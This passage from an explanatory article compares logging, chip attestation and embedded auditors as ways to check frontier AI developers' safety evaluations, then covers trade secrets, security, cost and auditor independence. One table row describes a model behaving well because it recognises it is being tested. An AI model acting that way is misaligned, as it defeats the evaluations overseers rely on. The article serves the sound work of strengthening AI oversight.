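| Developer tests a different model from the one it sells | Only if the entry is truthful | Detects it, if the servers for customers attest too | Might detect it |
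| Developer never logs or attests a run | Misses it | Misses it | Might learn of it from staff |
| Test is too easy or measures the wrong thing | Misses it | Misses it | Can detect it |
| Model behaves well because it recognises the test | Misses it | Misses it | Sometimes, from the chain of thought |

Neither technical method improves a poor test, and a score from such a test is uninformative even if it is attested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even simple AI systems effectively, and that evaluations become less accurate as the systems grow more complex.

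Attestation is harder in practice for agents. When other language models simulate an agent's surroundings, as in AISI's supply-chain test, the attestation would have to cover those models too. Otherwise, a developer could change the simulation without changing any hash in the statement. The method also requires trust in the chip's manufacturer. Anyone who extracted a chip's key could forge its statements, and the developer has the chip in its own building.

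### Secrets, security and dependence

Developers worry most that auditors will take trade secrets to a rival. According to Reuters, the measures under discussion include having employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers under strict terms. An auditor could also let only part of its team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises.

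This works less well when a secret is also evidence of danger. Details of how a developer trained a model may be valuable to competitors and also explain why the model misbehaves. OpenAI removed such details about its research model from the report on the Hugging Face attack. If a regulator could read the full text, the developer would no longer be the only judge of what to remove, though the public still couldn't see the removed details.

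Giving more people access also gives thieves more ways to get in. GovAI argues that embedding evaluators can improve security, because they work on the company's own systems under its controls instead of receiving sensitive access remotely. Logs and attestations pose less of this risk because the model never leaves the developer.

Cost is a weaker objection. Apollo's six people will spend 24 person-months at OpenAI, six times as much as the DeepMind review took. Placing a permanent team of that size at each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would take 36 people in total. These companies could easily afford the salaries, but finding that many experts who don't already have ties to a developer would be harder.

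The most difficult problem is that auditors depend on the developer. If Faculty's findings embarrassed Anthropic, Accenture could lose the audit fees and damage a much larger partnership. Financial auditors face a similar conflict because the companies they audit pay them. In 2002, after a series of accounting scandals, the US Congress created a body to inspect financial auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a counterpart for AI with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and that people wait before moving between an AI company and its auditor.

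An evaluator that refuses payment still faces some pressure, because it needs the developer's permission to return. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they had not agreed on the details when Transluce announced the pilot in November. Transluce may therefore have to write its first report on OpenAI while negotiating access for the next one.
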